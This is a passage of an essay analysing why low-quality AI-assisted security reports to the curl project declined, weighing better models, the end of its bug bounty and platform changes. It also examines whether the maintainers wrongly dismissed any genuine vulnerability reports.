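Better AI models are the most likely main cause. Stenberg asked on Mastodon, a social network, whether other open-source projects had noticed the same trend, and people from 27 of them said they had, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel. Those projects can't all have changed their payments and reporting platforms when curl did. The poll was informal, though, and people who had noticed the trend were more likely to answer. Better models also can't be the only cause, because capable AI tools and slop coexisted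 in 2025. The people using the tools may also have learned to check the results.

Ending payments probably drove away some people who were guessing in the hope of a reward. Reports became less frequent in February, but Stenberg wrote in an email on February 12, 2026 that slop had already reached the new inbox on GitHub. Another maintainer told him that reports had risen by 600% at a project that had never paid a bounty. Money also can't explain why curl got twice as many reports in the spring, when it paid nothing, as it had through 2025.

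The move to GitHub may have confused some senders for a while. In *curl security moves again*, Stenberg (2026) wondered whether returning to HackerOne would "again open the gates" to them. It didn't, which suggests the change of platform had little lasting effect on report quality. But the maintainers ended the bounty and changed platforms at the same time, just as the models were improving, so one project's history can't show how much each change contributed.

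The maintainers decide which reports to confirm, so the confirmed share would also have risen if they had become more willing to accept them. That could have affected some borderline cases, but it is unlikely to explain most of the change, because the team publishes a detailed account of each vulnerability and a fix that anyone can inspect. It seems more likely that the reports improved first and the team's opinion followed.

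Ending payment for reports also has no close equivalent for an AI monitor, because a monitor doesn't respond to money, shame or the risk of a ban as people who send reports do. A company has to improve the monitor or change how it selects flags.

### Whether the team dismissed a real report

Nobody is known to have found a genuine vulnerability among the reports that curl rejected as slop, but Stenberg's slides *Open Source Security in spite of AI* (2026) list "Risks us rejecting real reports" among the possible effects of the overload.

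No warning was lost in the best-documented dispute, because curl's team read the report and acted on it. The two sides disagreed only about whether to call the fault a vulnerability. The reporter had found that curl could accept the wrong security certificate for a web address beginning with a dot. The team fixed this in December 2025 but refused to list it as a vulnerability because it judged an attack too improbable. The reporter appealed to MITRE, an organisation that rules on such disputes, and MITRE sided with curl on June 24, 2026, according to Stenberg (2026), in *a CVE dispute*.

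During the July pause, Stenberg ignored one report that someone sent to his private email address, and he hasn't said what it contained. Other warnings could have been lost without a record, because someone who had found a real flaw might have kept quiet for fear of public ridicule, or spent their time on a project that still paid. Stenberg had recognised beforehand that ending the bounty might put off some highly skilled researchers.

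The lack of a known case is therefore only mildly reassuring, especially as nobody seems to have systematically rechecked the rejected reports. Curl received roughly 200 reports in 2025, judging by the later comparison of rates, and its policy is to publish even the invalid ones once it has dealt with them. Rechecking them at half an hour each would take only about 100 hours. It would be quicker to start by comparing the rejected reports with the vulnerabilities that curl has fixed since, because any match would be a real warning that the team had dismissed.
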